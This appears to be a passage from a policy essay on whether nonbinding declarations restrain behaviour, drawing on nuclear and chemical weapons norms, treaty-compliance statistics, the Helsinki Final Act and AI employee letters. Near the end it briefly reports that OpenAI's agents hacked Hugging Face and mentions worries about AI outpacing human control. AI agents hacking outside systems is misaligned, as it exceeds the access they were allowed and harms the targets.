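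A more basic reply, from Tannenwald's account, is that by the 1960s the taboo operated mainly among officials and in institutions such as arms control agreements. Reid Pauly's 2018 study gives this some support, because he found that the American officials and experts who played Cold War wargames were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* likewise calls the survey evidence impressive but theoretically problematic as a guide to non-use. However, only one of the three mechanisms Tannenwald identifies is leaders' own convictions, and the other two are opinion at home and opinion abroad. The surveys suggest that a president like Nixon, who had few convictions on this subject, could find more public support for a nuclear strike than he expected, though they don't show that McNamara lacked convictions.

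### How a minor declaration outlawed gas

The norm against using nuclear weapons began without a founding text, and the United States resisted any specific legal ban on first use. The nuclear case is therefore good evidence that a norm can restrain a powerful state, but weaker evidence that a declaration can create one. The history of chemical weapons is more informative about declarations.

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Price and Tannenwald explain in *Norms and Deterrence* that no such weapon existed at the time, and that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. The ban applied only in wars between states that had joined it and lapsed if any other state entered the fighting.

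In April 1915 German troops near Ypres released chlorine from cylinders, which the literal wording of the Hague ban, written about shells, did not cover. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Other armies soon used gas too, and by the end of the war the ban looked like a failure.

The prohibition on gas weapons revived partly by accident. After the First World War, the American and British chemical industries wanted tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid closure, so both exaggerated what gas could do to cities. Campaigners for a ban used the same frightening stories. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its first use. The delegates agreed because they believed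 they were only repeating existing rules and that nobody would have to stop preparing for gas warfare.

The Washington treaty never took effect, but diplomats used its clause on gas as the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the main rule against chemical warfare for most of the century. Price and Tannenwald think governments would probably not have agreed to any of these later bans without the Hague declaration. Although armies had ignored the declaration, it and the Washington treaty helped produce a lasting rule because each gave the next negotiators something to reaffirm. This is the best historical evidence that a weak prohibition can matter, though the lasting rule came only after a quarter of a century and a world war.

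The 1925 Geneva Protocol was binding but had large gaps. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many other countries reserved the right to use gas against states that had not joined or that used it first, so the Protocol was mostly a promise not to use gas first. The United States signed it but did not ratify it until 1975. In the 1920s, senators had argued that gas was more humane than bayonets and shrapnel. Japan did not ratify it until 1970.

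### The Second World War

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and many people expected gas warfare to be routine in the next European war. Japan used gas in China, and the Nazis murdered people with it in their death camps, but the armies in Europe and the Pacific hardly used it on the battlefield during the Second World War.

Historians agree to an unusual extent on three reasons for this restraint. Each side threatened to retaliate, many leaders and voters were disgusted by gas, and the armed forces were unprepared to use it. The threat of retaliation was clearly important. Germany had invented nerve agents, which the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. In June 1943 President Roosevelt promised that the United States would use gas only if its enemies did so first, which was both a nonbinding prohibition on his own forces and a threat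 to retaliate.

Richard Price, who wrote the leading history of the norm, accepts that fear and unreadiness mattered but argues that both need explaining. Price and Tannenwald argue that armies were unprepared partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. They also ask why governments would fear gas attacks more than firebombing or the sinking of civilian ships, which they carried out despite the risk of retaliation. Troops could protect themselves from gas better than from most new weapons. They answer that politicians had spent decades describing gas as something civilised countries did not use, so using it meant more than the damage alone would suggest.

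The Pacific islands provide the best evidence for this view. Japanese soldiers had dug into caves and tunnels, where gas would have been very effective, and according to Price and Tannenwald, the United States faced no threat of retaliation there. It was also not bound by the Protocol, yet it did not use gas. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, did raise the idea in May 1945, so using gas was still thinkable, though unpopular.

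### Iraq and Syria

Iraq joined the Protocol in 1931 but began using gas against Iran in 1983. In March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas in the town of Halabja. United Nations investigators confirmed the use of gas during the war, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of the war, then claimed a right to defend itself while still endorsing the general ban.

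Price treats the denials as a sign of the norm's strength. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, he contrasted them with the First World War, when people argued openly that gas was humane. Nobody makes that argument now, and by hiding their use of gas, the Iraqis helped confirm that it was aberrant. This is a fair reading of how attitudes changed, but lying about an atrocity is much easier than not committing it. The norm seems to have affected what Iraq's leaders said far more than what they did.

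In August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Obama had called chemical weapons a "red line" a year earlier, and he now threatened air strikes. Under a deal between Russia and the United States, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The threat of force clearly contributed to Syria's decision, so the episode is poor evidence that words alone can change behaviour.

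Chemical attacks in Syria continued. By early 2019 the Global Public Policy Institute, a research group in Berlin, had counted 336 over the whole war, almost all by the government and most with chlorine. Chlorine is legal to own because it has ordinary uses such as treating water, and this makes attacks with it easier to deny. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 after another sarin attack, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018.

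Critics asked why Western governments were so outraged by a weapon that had killed only a small fraction of the war's victims. In Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), Price concedes that death by gas may be no worse than death by shellfire, and that condemning gas makes conventional weapons seem normal, but he thinks the taboo is worth keeping. Tannenwald found a similar side effect in the Gulf War, when American officials rejected nuclear weapons but bombed Iraq's electricity and water systems, indirectly causing many civilian deaths.

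### Which rules lacked enforcement

People often call these norms "unenforced", which blurs some important differences:

| Rule | Is it binding? | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, 1899 | Yes, between members | No enforcement body |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Yes, with many reservations | No inspectors or enforcement body; states could retaliate |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes, and it bans possession as well as use | Inspectors, loss of members' rights, referral to the UN |
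| Nuclear non-use | No treaty accepted by nuclear-armed states bans use outright | Retaliation and political costs |

Some nuclear-armed states have made narrower legal promises, such as not to use nuclear weapons against members of certain nuclear-free zones. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake. A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons completely, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Nuclear non-use is therefore the closest of the four rules to a nonbinding prohibition. It has the best record of the four, but breaking it also risks the most frightening punishment.

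The norm against chemical weapons had a mixed record by 2025. All but a handful of states belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria's new government, which replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024, promised to get rid of what he had hidden. But the Convention's inspectors found a riot-control gas, which armies may not use in war, in samples that Ukraine had collected at the front. The United States accused Russia of using a more dangerous choking agent there, and accused Sudan's army of carrying out chemical attacks in 2024. Both governments denied the accusations.

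The norm against using nuclear weapons has held, but leaders talk more freely about breaking it than they did in the 1990s. Russian officials have hinted at nuclear use since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in November 2024 Russia widened the circumstances in which its doctrine allows nuclear use. G20 leaders declared in 2022 that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range warheads expired in February 2026.

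### What held the norms up

Both norms concern acts that are hard to hide. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and sarin leaves traces that chemists can identify weeks later. Nixon's case suggests how much this matters, since he seems to have held back mainly because of the reaction he expected.

People could also see and hear the weapons' victims. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have spent decades describing what happened to them, and photographs from Halabja and videos from Ghouta reached people who would never read a treaty. Price told BackStory that people never got used to pictures of civilians choking on gas, and he attributes the taboo's strength more to history than to law.

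A clear boundary also helped. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, described to State Department planners several devices whose nuclear explosions would have only conventional effects on the target. The planners rejected all of them, even one for which the nuclear explosion would take place in the United States. A rule against every nuclear explosion leaves no room to argue about small or clean ones, though it looks irrational from a purely military point of view. The chemical norm has been weakest where its boundary is least clear, as with Germany's cylinders, Syria's chlorine and the riot-control gas in Ukraine.

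Nuclear weapons are hard to make and only nine states have them, so each can watch the others and a newcomer attracts attention early. Poison gas is much easier to produce. Members of a Japanese cult made sarin and released it on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing more than a dozen people.

Finally, many potential users had reason to fear retaliation. Most of the clearest violations of the gas norm since 1925 were against people who could not retaliate in kind, including Ethiopians, Chinese soldiers, Kurdish villagers and Syrian rebels. Price and Tannenwald attribute part of this pattern to prejudice, since the early rules were meant for wars between "civilised" countries and Italy claimed that Ethiopia did not qualify. Prejudice and the victims' inability to retaliate both fit the Ethiopian case, but prejudice does little to explain why Syria's government gassed its own citizens. The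 American decisions not to use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf are the best evidence that a norm can restrain a state when its enemy cannot retaliate in kind.

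## Statistical and survey studies of international commitments

Historians study decisions like those in Korea and Vietnam because the records are unusually good, so it is hard to know how typical those decisions are. Statistical studies cover many more countries, including those where nothing dramatic happened. Their main difficulty is that governments choose which commitments to make. If the governments that sign a text would have behaved well anyway, they will look better than governments that don't sign, even if the text has no effect. Political scientists' most detailed debate about this selection effect concerns a clause in the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

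### The argument over Article VIII

A country that is short of dollars may want to stop its importers from buying them. Article VIII of the IMF treaty forbids members that have accepted it from restricting payments for things like imports and interest. Acceptance is voluntary, permanent and legally binding. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely penalises a breach, so the article is a useful test of whether a commitment can work with little enforcement.

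Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared 133 IMF members over an average of 20 years each. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26 per cent of the years in the data, while the others did so in 76 per cent. Much of this gap had economic causes, so Simmons adjusted for trade shocks, growth, reserves and other conditions. After these adjustments, an otherwise identical country had a 69 per cent chance of restricting payments if it had accepted the article and an 87 per cent chance if it had not. The effect averaged 18 percentage points, peaked at about 27 points two years after a country had lifted its restrictions, and had almost disappeared by the sixth year.

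Simmons thought governments complied because investors and traders would stop trusting those that broke their word. Among countries that had accepted the article, a breach was about 62 percentage points more likely in a region where breaches were common than in one where they were rare. This pattern resembles the conditional cooperation of students in public-goods games, though Simmons's explanation is that investors and traders forgive a government for doing what its competitors do. Countries that were borrowing from the IMF broke the rule more often, so pressure from the IMF doesn't seem to explain compliance.

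von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data and compared Simmons's method to testing a drug by letting patients decide whether to take it. Starting about four years before countries accepted Article VIII, the share restricting payments fell from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF usually urged countries to accept the article only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Good behaviour therefore seems to have led to the commitment at least as much as the reverse.

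Simmons had adjusted for conditions she could measure, but there are no data on a government's determination to open its economy. Von Stein therefore estimated jointly which countries sign and which restrict payments. If countries that sign unexpectedly, given their economies, also tend to restrict payments less than expected, some hidden trait probably causes both, and the method removes its estimated influence. After this correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

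On this account, investors can still learn from signatures which governments mean to comply, provided that preparing to sign takes enough political effort that only those governments do it.

In their reply to von Stein, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue that a treaty can both attract well-behaved governments and hold them to their promise when circumstances change. They also say that early improvement may be an effect of the treaty, if governments prepare before they commit. Their technical objections are more damaging. When they switched off the correction for hidden traits in von Stein's model, the first-year estimate rose only from about 10 to 14 points, so most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, such as how each adjusted for time.

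They then matched countries that signed with similar ones that did not, using membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital as signs of political will. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 43 points. About a third of the signatories were left out of the comparison because they had no good match. Matching also cannot correct for differences that nobody has measured.

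Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, went back to the dispute with a method that allows for hidden traits but makes weaker assumptions about them. They concluded that both sides were partly right:

| Estimate | How it deals with selection | Reduction in the chance of restrictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | Not at all | 50 |
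| Simmons | Adjusts for measured conditions | 18 on average, 27 at the peak |
| von Stein | Also models hidden traits | 13 in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matches similar countries | 24 in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Models hidden traits more flexibly | 6 for signatories, lasting about ten years |

All four studies found that signing helped at least briefly, so the commitment probably had some effect of its own. But the largest estimate is several times the smallest, even though the studies used much the same data on one article of one treaty. Article VIII also had advantages that no AI declaration has. The IMF published figures from which anyone could work out who was complying, and investors could take their money elsewhere.

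### Human rights treaties

Most human rights treaties are legally binding but weakly enforced, and in that respect they are closer to declarations. Investors have less reason to care whether a government tortures prisoners, and the government faces no threat of retaliation in kind.

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas, including torture and the fairness of trials. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better practices than those that had not, but the difference was small and breaches were common. Hathaway wrote in a later summary that members and non-members of the Convention against Torture were nearly indistinguishable in how much they tortured. Some countries that had ratified treaties did worse than those that had not.

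One explanation is that governments ratify treaties as an easy substitute for reform. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied government repression between 1976 and 1999 and called this the "paradox of empty promises". Governments often ratified treaties for show, and some then behaved worse. But they also found that practices improved through global civil society, whose campaigners drew on the legitimacy that human rights had acquired. On this reading, a treaty may have little direct legal effect and still help a government's critics.

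Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. In 2008 James Vreeland found that dictatorships with several political parties were more likely to torture and also more likely to join the torture convention, because opposition groups were strong enough to threaten the ruler and to demand concessions. Comparing members with non-members would therefore understate any good the convention did.

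The measurements may be misleading too. Most of these studies score countries from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that the reports' writers have become stricter, looking harder for abuse and counting more acts as abuse, so a country could improve and still get the same score. Once he corrected for this, members of the torture convention had better records than non-members. This result removes one of the most discouraging findings, but the association is still weak evidence that joining caused the better records.

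Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, addressed selection bias by estimating how willing each government was to join treaties in general and comparing governments that were similarly willing. Lupu found that the convention on discrimination against women significantly improved women's rights, but the torture convention and the main treaty on civil and political rights had no noticeable effect. This difference may be partly because discrimination in laws, schools and public jobs is easier to see than abuse in police cells.

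*Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2009) offers another explanation for such mixed results. People in a stable democracy already have courts and elections, so a treaty adds little, and people in a harsh dictatorship can't safely use one. Simmons found the clearest benefits in countries between these extremes, where citizens had both a reason to invoke the treaty and some chance of success. For example, the torture convention appeared to reduce torture in countries moving towards democracy but not in established democracies or stable dictatorships. An average over all three groups would show almost no effect.

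By the same reasoning, whether anybody inside a signatory country can use an AI declaration would matter more than how many governments sign it. Using it is difficult in countries with no frontier developer to confront.

### A synthesis of 224 studies

The broadest review is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The team went through 24,096 records, Steven Hoffman told Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 studies that measured the effect of a treaty between more than two countries. They pooled the results of the 82 stronger studies.

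Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that future treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. Of the design features examined, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed able to make these treaties more effective. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures did not.

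This finding weakens the case for the *Paris Declaration*, which relies on transparency and has no penalties. However, governments don't adopt enforcement clauses at random. They may accept penalties only where they already expect to comply, in which case the clause would accompany good results without causing them. The team's original plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, also counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, alongside fines. If the final analysis kept that broad definition, some of the apparent benefit could have come from public criticism, which a declaration can also provoke.

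The review also provides little information about the size of effects. To combine outcomes as different as trade and child labour, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). An effect of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5 gives a Z of 4, while an effect of 10 points with a standard error of 5 gives a Z of only 2, although the effect is five times as large. A pooled result near zero can also hide a mix of treaties that helped and treaties that did harm. For instance, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the main trade agreement was associated with less.

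Expressive theories get more support from the finding that studies measuring change from signing report larger effects than those measuring it from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than the legal duty that follows. If so, a nonbinding declaration could produce some of the same benefit, since governments negotiate and sign those too. But in the Article VIII data, countries had changed their behaviour before they signed, so a study that measures from signing may attribute to the signature a change that was already under way.

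### Declarations compared with binding law

Governments will often accept a more demanding target when it isn't binding, so an ambitious declaration might achieve more than a modest treaty. Even if most treaties fail, then, nonbinding texts may not do worse. They would be expected to do worse if they had the same content and signatories as the treaties, because the treaties would differ only in adding a legal duty.

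The best-known example is pollution in the North Sea. The surrounding states had binding conventions on dumping and on pollution from land in the early 1970s, but the officials who ran them moved slowly. Ministers then began to meet at separate conferences. In a nonbinding declaration in London in 1987, they pledged to cut the nutrients and dangerous substances reaching vulnerable parts of the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995, and set dates for ending the dumping of industrial waste and the burning of waste at sea.

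The results were better than the earlier record. Burning at sea stopped ahead of schedule, and most of the states met their phosphorus target. They largely missed their nitrogen target. Much of the nitrogen comes from farms, where cuts were more expensive and farmers resisted them.

In a 2006 article, Jon Birger Skjærseth, Olav Schram Stokke and Jørgen Wettestad compared these declarations with the binding conventions and argued that the soft form helped ministers agree quickly on ambitious goals, while binding rules were better for carrying them out. The declarations and binding rules also worked together. Ministers came back every few years to a public report on their progress, the older commissions took up many of the targets, and the European Community passed binding laws on sewage and farm nitrates in 1991. The declarations therefore seem to have mattered mostly because they sped up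 and toughened the law that followed.

Other events also put pressure on governments to act. A warehouse fire in Switzerland had poisoned the Rhine in 1986, and in 1988 thousands of seals died and a huge algal bloom spread along the Scandinavian coast. Governments might have acted without the London declaration, but its precise percentages and dates probably made it harder for them to do less once press coverage declined.

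Bank regulation is a similar case. In 1988 central bankers and supervisors from the leading economies agreed in Basel that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. The accord was not a treaty, but national regulators wrote it into their own rules, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version. A 1999 review for the Basel Committee by Patricia Jackson and colleagues found that the average ratio among large banks in the leading economies rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. Selection is a concern even here, because the average bank was already above the minimum in 1988. The accord was also nonbinding only between governments, since a bank that ignored its own regulator could lose its licence.

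Nonbinding agreements have a weaker record when nobody turns them into domestic rules. In 2010 members of the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code to discourage rich countries from recruiting health workers whom poorer countries needed. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* describes interviews about the code's effect in four high-income countries. Four years after adoption, most interviewees said that the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. Others had said much the same eleven months after adoption. The evaluation points to three things that help an agreement work: incentives that suit the participants, some way of encouraging compliance, and well-funded groups that press for it. Hospitals short of nurses had a strong incentive to keep recruiting. Interviews can miss gradual change, but officials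 who wanted credit for a new policy had good reason to mention it.

*A Critical Evaluation of International Agreements Towards a Revised Categorization* directly compares legal forms across ten cross-border conservation areas in southern Africa. Four are based on treaties and the others on agreements, memoranda or a protocol. Legal form did not correlate with how well the areas performed. Ten cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the result fits the impression from the North Sea and Basel that a text's legal status matters less than what governments do with it at home.

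### What voters think of broken promises

Audience costs at home can restrain a leader only if voters object to broken promises. Researchers can test whether they do by describing a policy to a large sample of people and telling a randomly chosen half that it would break an international commitment. Random assignment removes the selection effect.

Michael Tomz surveyed people in 2008 about American trade sanctions against Burma. They were less willing to support sanctions when they read that these would violate an international agreement. Geoffrey Wallace reported in 2013 that information about international law also reduced support for torture, though modestly. Adam Chilton found a small effect in 2014 when he told Americans that holding prisoners in solitary confinement violated human rights treaties.

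The torture result has not held up in every test. Chilton and Mila Versteeg ran their own experiment in 2016 and found that neither international law nor the US constitution significantly reduced support for torture. A bare majority of those who read no legal argument favoured it. People who think torture saves lives may care little which document forbids it, and someone who believes a rival's AI will decide the next war could feel the same way about an AI red line.

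The most useful of these experiments for nonbinding texts concerns the Paris Agreement on climate change. The agreement is a treaty, but the emissions targets countries set under it are not legally binding, and it relies on social pressure. In 2022 Dustin Tingley and Tomz reported that Americans more strongly supported keeping their country's promises after reading that foreign governments had criticised it for falling short. Criticism had the most effect when a country had kept part of its promise, and a government could weaken that effect by defending its record. Democrats responded more than Republicans. People can therefore object to a broken promise even when it breaks no law, at least if somebody points it out.

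Everyone in an experiment reads about the breach, but that rarely happens outside experiments. If the news moves opinion by 6 points among those who hear it, and one voter in ten hears it, national opinion moves by 0.6 points, which few politicians would notice. A government can also deny the breach or argue that the text does not apply, as Chinese and American officials could because their versions of the Shenzhen understanding differ. A respondent who disapproves of a policy may still vote for the party behind it because of taxes or schools.

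None of these experiments was about AI. A researcher could describe a company about to release a system that can copy itself, and tell each group of respondents that the release would go against either a treaty, a declaration by governments or a statement by scientists. Comparing their answers would show how much legal status adds to the message. But the results might not apply to the executives and engineers who would decide on the release, because they know far more about the system than most voters and have more to lose by holding it back.

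## How employees, whistleblowers and campaigners use nonbinding texts

Most voters will never hear that an AI company has crossed a red line unless an employee or a campaign group tells them. A declaration can help such people, for example by giving them a public commitment to quote. An engineer who tells her manager that a planned system is too dangerous is only offering an opinion, and the manager can reply with his own. But if the system can copy itself and the company's chief scientist has signed a statement against such systems, the engineer can quote it. The manager then has to explain why the statement does not apply or why the company has changed its mind.

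Objecting in a group is also safer, and a text gives people the same words to sign at the same time. Suppose a company would dismiss five protesters, chosen at random, but needs its staff too much to dismiss more. An engineer who will accept a 10 per cent risk of dismissal won't sign a letter with nine colleagues, because her risk would be 50 per cent, but she will sign with 49, because it would fall to 10 per cent. Fifty such engineers may still stay silent if none of them knows about the others.

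People who quote a declaration might have protested without it. The evidence that a text mattered is stronger if people who had stayed out of a dispute joined it because of the text, or if officials then conceded something they had previously refused.

### The Helsinki Final Act

The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act, signed on 1 August 1975 by the leaders of 35 states, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost all of Europe. They agreed that it was not a treaty. The Soviet government mainly wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders. In return it accepted a principle on human rights, covering freedom of thought and religion and people's right to know and act upon their rights. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, assured nervous colleagues that they would still be masters in their own house. Soviet newspapers printed the whole text.

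In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow, named for its aim of promoting the fulfilment of the Helsinki Final Act. The name presented the dissidents as helping the government to keep its word. They collected complaints from religious believers, prisoners' relatives and Jews who could not get permission to emigrate, and addressed their reports to the governments that had signed the Act. Similar groups soon formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia.

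Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) calls this route the *boomerang pattern*. Citizens whose own government ignores them send information to allies abroad, who persuade other governments to pressure the first one. In this case the main ally was Millicent Fenwick, a member of the US Congress who had met dissidents in Moscow in August 1975. She proposed a commission to monitor the agreement, and Congress created it the following June, although Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, opposed it. American diplomats then raised individual prisoners' cases at the signatories' review meetings in Belgrade and later in Madrid.

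Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Final Act started this process and eventually helped to end communist rule. Western governments had not planned to make human rights central to their dealings with Moscow, so he credits the monitoring groups and their allies with changing policy in the West as well as in the East. He also traces the effect under Mikhail Gorbachev, whose diplomats offered in 1986 to host a human rights conference in Moscow. Before agreeing, Western governments wanted the Soviet government to release prisoners and make emigration easier, and by early 1989 it had done much of this.

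But the Final Act gave little protection to the people who quoted it. The police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. The Moscow group's last free members disbanded it in 1982. An observer that year could reasonably have called the Final Act a failure.

### Economic decline and Soviet politics

Other scholars think money and Soviet politics mattered more. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline made the Soviet empire too expensive to keep. The price of oil, a main source of Soviet foreign earnings, roughly halved in 1986. Stephen Kotkin emphasises that Eastern Europe's communist governments had borrowed heavily from the West, and that organised opposition was tiny outside Poland. Charter 77, a Czechoslovak movement that appealed to the Final Act, had fewer than 2,000 signatories by 1989 in a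 country of about 15 million. Earlier Soviet leaders had sent troops into Hungary and Czechoslovakia, but Gorbachev declined to send them in 1989.

Albania was the only communist state in Europe that had not signed the Helsinki Final Act, and communist rule ended there too, slightly later than elsewhere. The Final Act was therefore not necessary for a communist government to fall, though Albanians had already seen other communist governments in the region fall.

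Thomas's argument is much more convincing about the monitoring groups than about the collapse. Orlov's group took its name and purpose from the Final Act, and the American commission would have had nothing to monitor without it. But dissidents also appealed to other texts. Protesters in Moscow had asked the government to respect its own constitution in 1965. The founders of Charter 77 also relied on two UN human rights covenants that legally bound Czechoslovakia, and the Polish strikers who created Solidarity in 1980 cited a binding convention on trade unions.

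The Final Act added an audience of 34 other governments that had signed the same text and agreed to meet again. Some could also offer things the Soviet Union wanted, such as trade and credit. The groups achieved little until Soviet leaders wanted better relations with the West, which fits Simmons's finding that human rights treaties help most where citizens have some chance of success.

### Google's weapons pledge

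When Google employees learned in 2018 about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, they had no declaration to quote. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began by saying they believed Google should not be in the business of war. They mentioned the company's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", but mostly argued from their own convictions. About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later Pichai published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

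Employees could then use the text their protest had produced, with mixed results. In August 2018 about 1,400 of them signed a letter about Dragonfly, a plan for a censored search engine in China. They complained that the project had gone ahead in secret despite the principles, and concluded that the principles alone were not enough. Google eventually dropped Dragonfly, but politicians and human rights groups had also attacked it. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the certifications, so it may have been unlikely to win the contract anyway.

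The pledge had less effect as military work became more attractive. In May 2024, about 200 employees of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, signed a letter arguing that the company's military contracts went against the principles. Three months later, *Time* reported that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025, Google deleted the list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons. Two executives explained that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. The revised principles still mention international law and human rights, but an employee who objects to a weapons contract can no longer cite an explicit commitment against such work and has to argue about what international law and human rights require.

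Employees have also defended limits that another company set. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* (2026). The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. Anthropic's refusal gave the signatories two clear limits to defend, though the threat to a competitor probably motivated them more than the wording of those limits did.

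### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, staff at the leading AI companies published another employee statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They warned that AI systems might soon speed up AI research beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they wanted the ability to slow development and did not call for a pause.

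The signatories said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". This is the problem in the game of restraint, where a developer that holds back alone does worst. An employee who accepts that reasoning can want the whole industry to slow down without asking her own employer to go first. This makes the letter easier to sign and less of a challenge to the employer.

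A copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By the next afternoon there were more than 1,200, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, which is surprising because the request was mild and at least one of the companies' leaders, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, also signed. Some may dislike publicity, but others may have doubted that the number of signatories would protect them.

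OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement quoted by thezvi, it said that the world would need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast after the Hugging Face attack that it might be necessary to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. Since executives seem to have shared their staff's worry and also wanted the government to deal with it, the letter is poor evidence that employees can use a text to force their employer to act.

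Outsiders could still use the employees' letter. On 4 September the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety wrote their own letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They said that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and called on the companies to work together. The employees had addressed their request to the federal government, but the lawmakers used the employees' phrase to make a demand of the companies. A company that has endorsed pacing in general will find it awkward to reject this demand, but it can say that the tools do not exist yet, and the employees' letter supports that excuse.

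### Campaigners at the United Nations

Campaign groups often time their demands for the week in September when world leaders gather at the UN. In 2025 the organisers of the Global Call planned to present it that week at an event held by AI Safety Connect, which brings diplomats and AI safety researchers together. A year later, campaigners could use a text from heads of government.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research organisation, responded to the Call for Control within days. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, described the growing support for action as inspiring but insufficient. He demanded that every country license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for significant harm and bar unsafe companies from its market (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially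 *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones.

His colleague Mark Brakel used the leaders' words more directly. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), he said that heads of state had recognised for the first time that companies could not manage the risks of AI alone. He then argued for binding oversight, immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, and investment in hardware that could help verify a future deal between the United States and China. Keck and Sikkink call this tactic *accountability politics*, in which campaigners treat a government's public statement as an admission and ask it to act accordingly.

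However, the demands go far beyond the admission. A Soviet official who jailed a believer was violating a text his government had signed, whereas a prime minister who has agreed that AI must remain under human control can truthfully say she never promised licences or prison sentences. The institute was also already warning about self-improving AI in June, three months before the Call for Control, so the leaders gave it a new argument for demands it was likely to make anyway.

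The boomerang pattern also depends on a government having something to withhold. Few signatories of the Call for Control have a frontier developer to regulate, and Aguirre notes that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week. The EU has more leverage because AI companies want to sell there. Exclusion from markets is therefore the most promising of Aguirre's demands for putting outside pressure on American companies, though it is also one of the most harmful to a country that wants to use their products.

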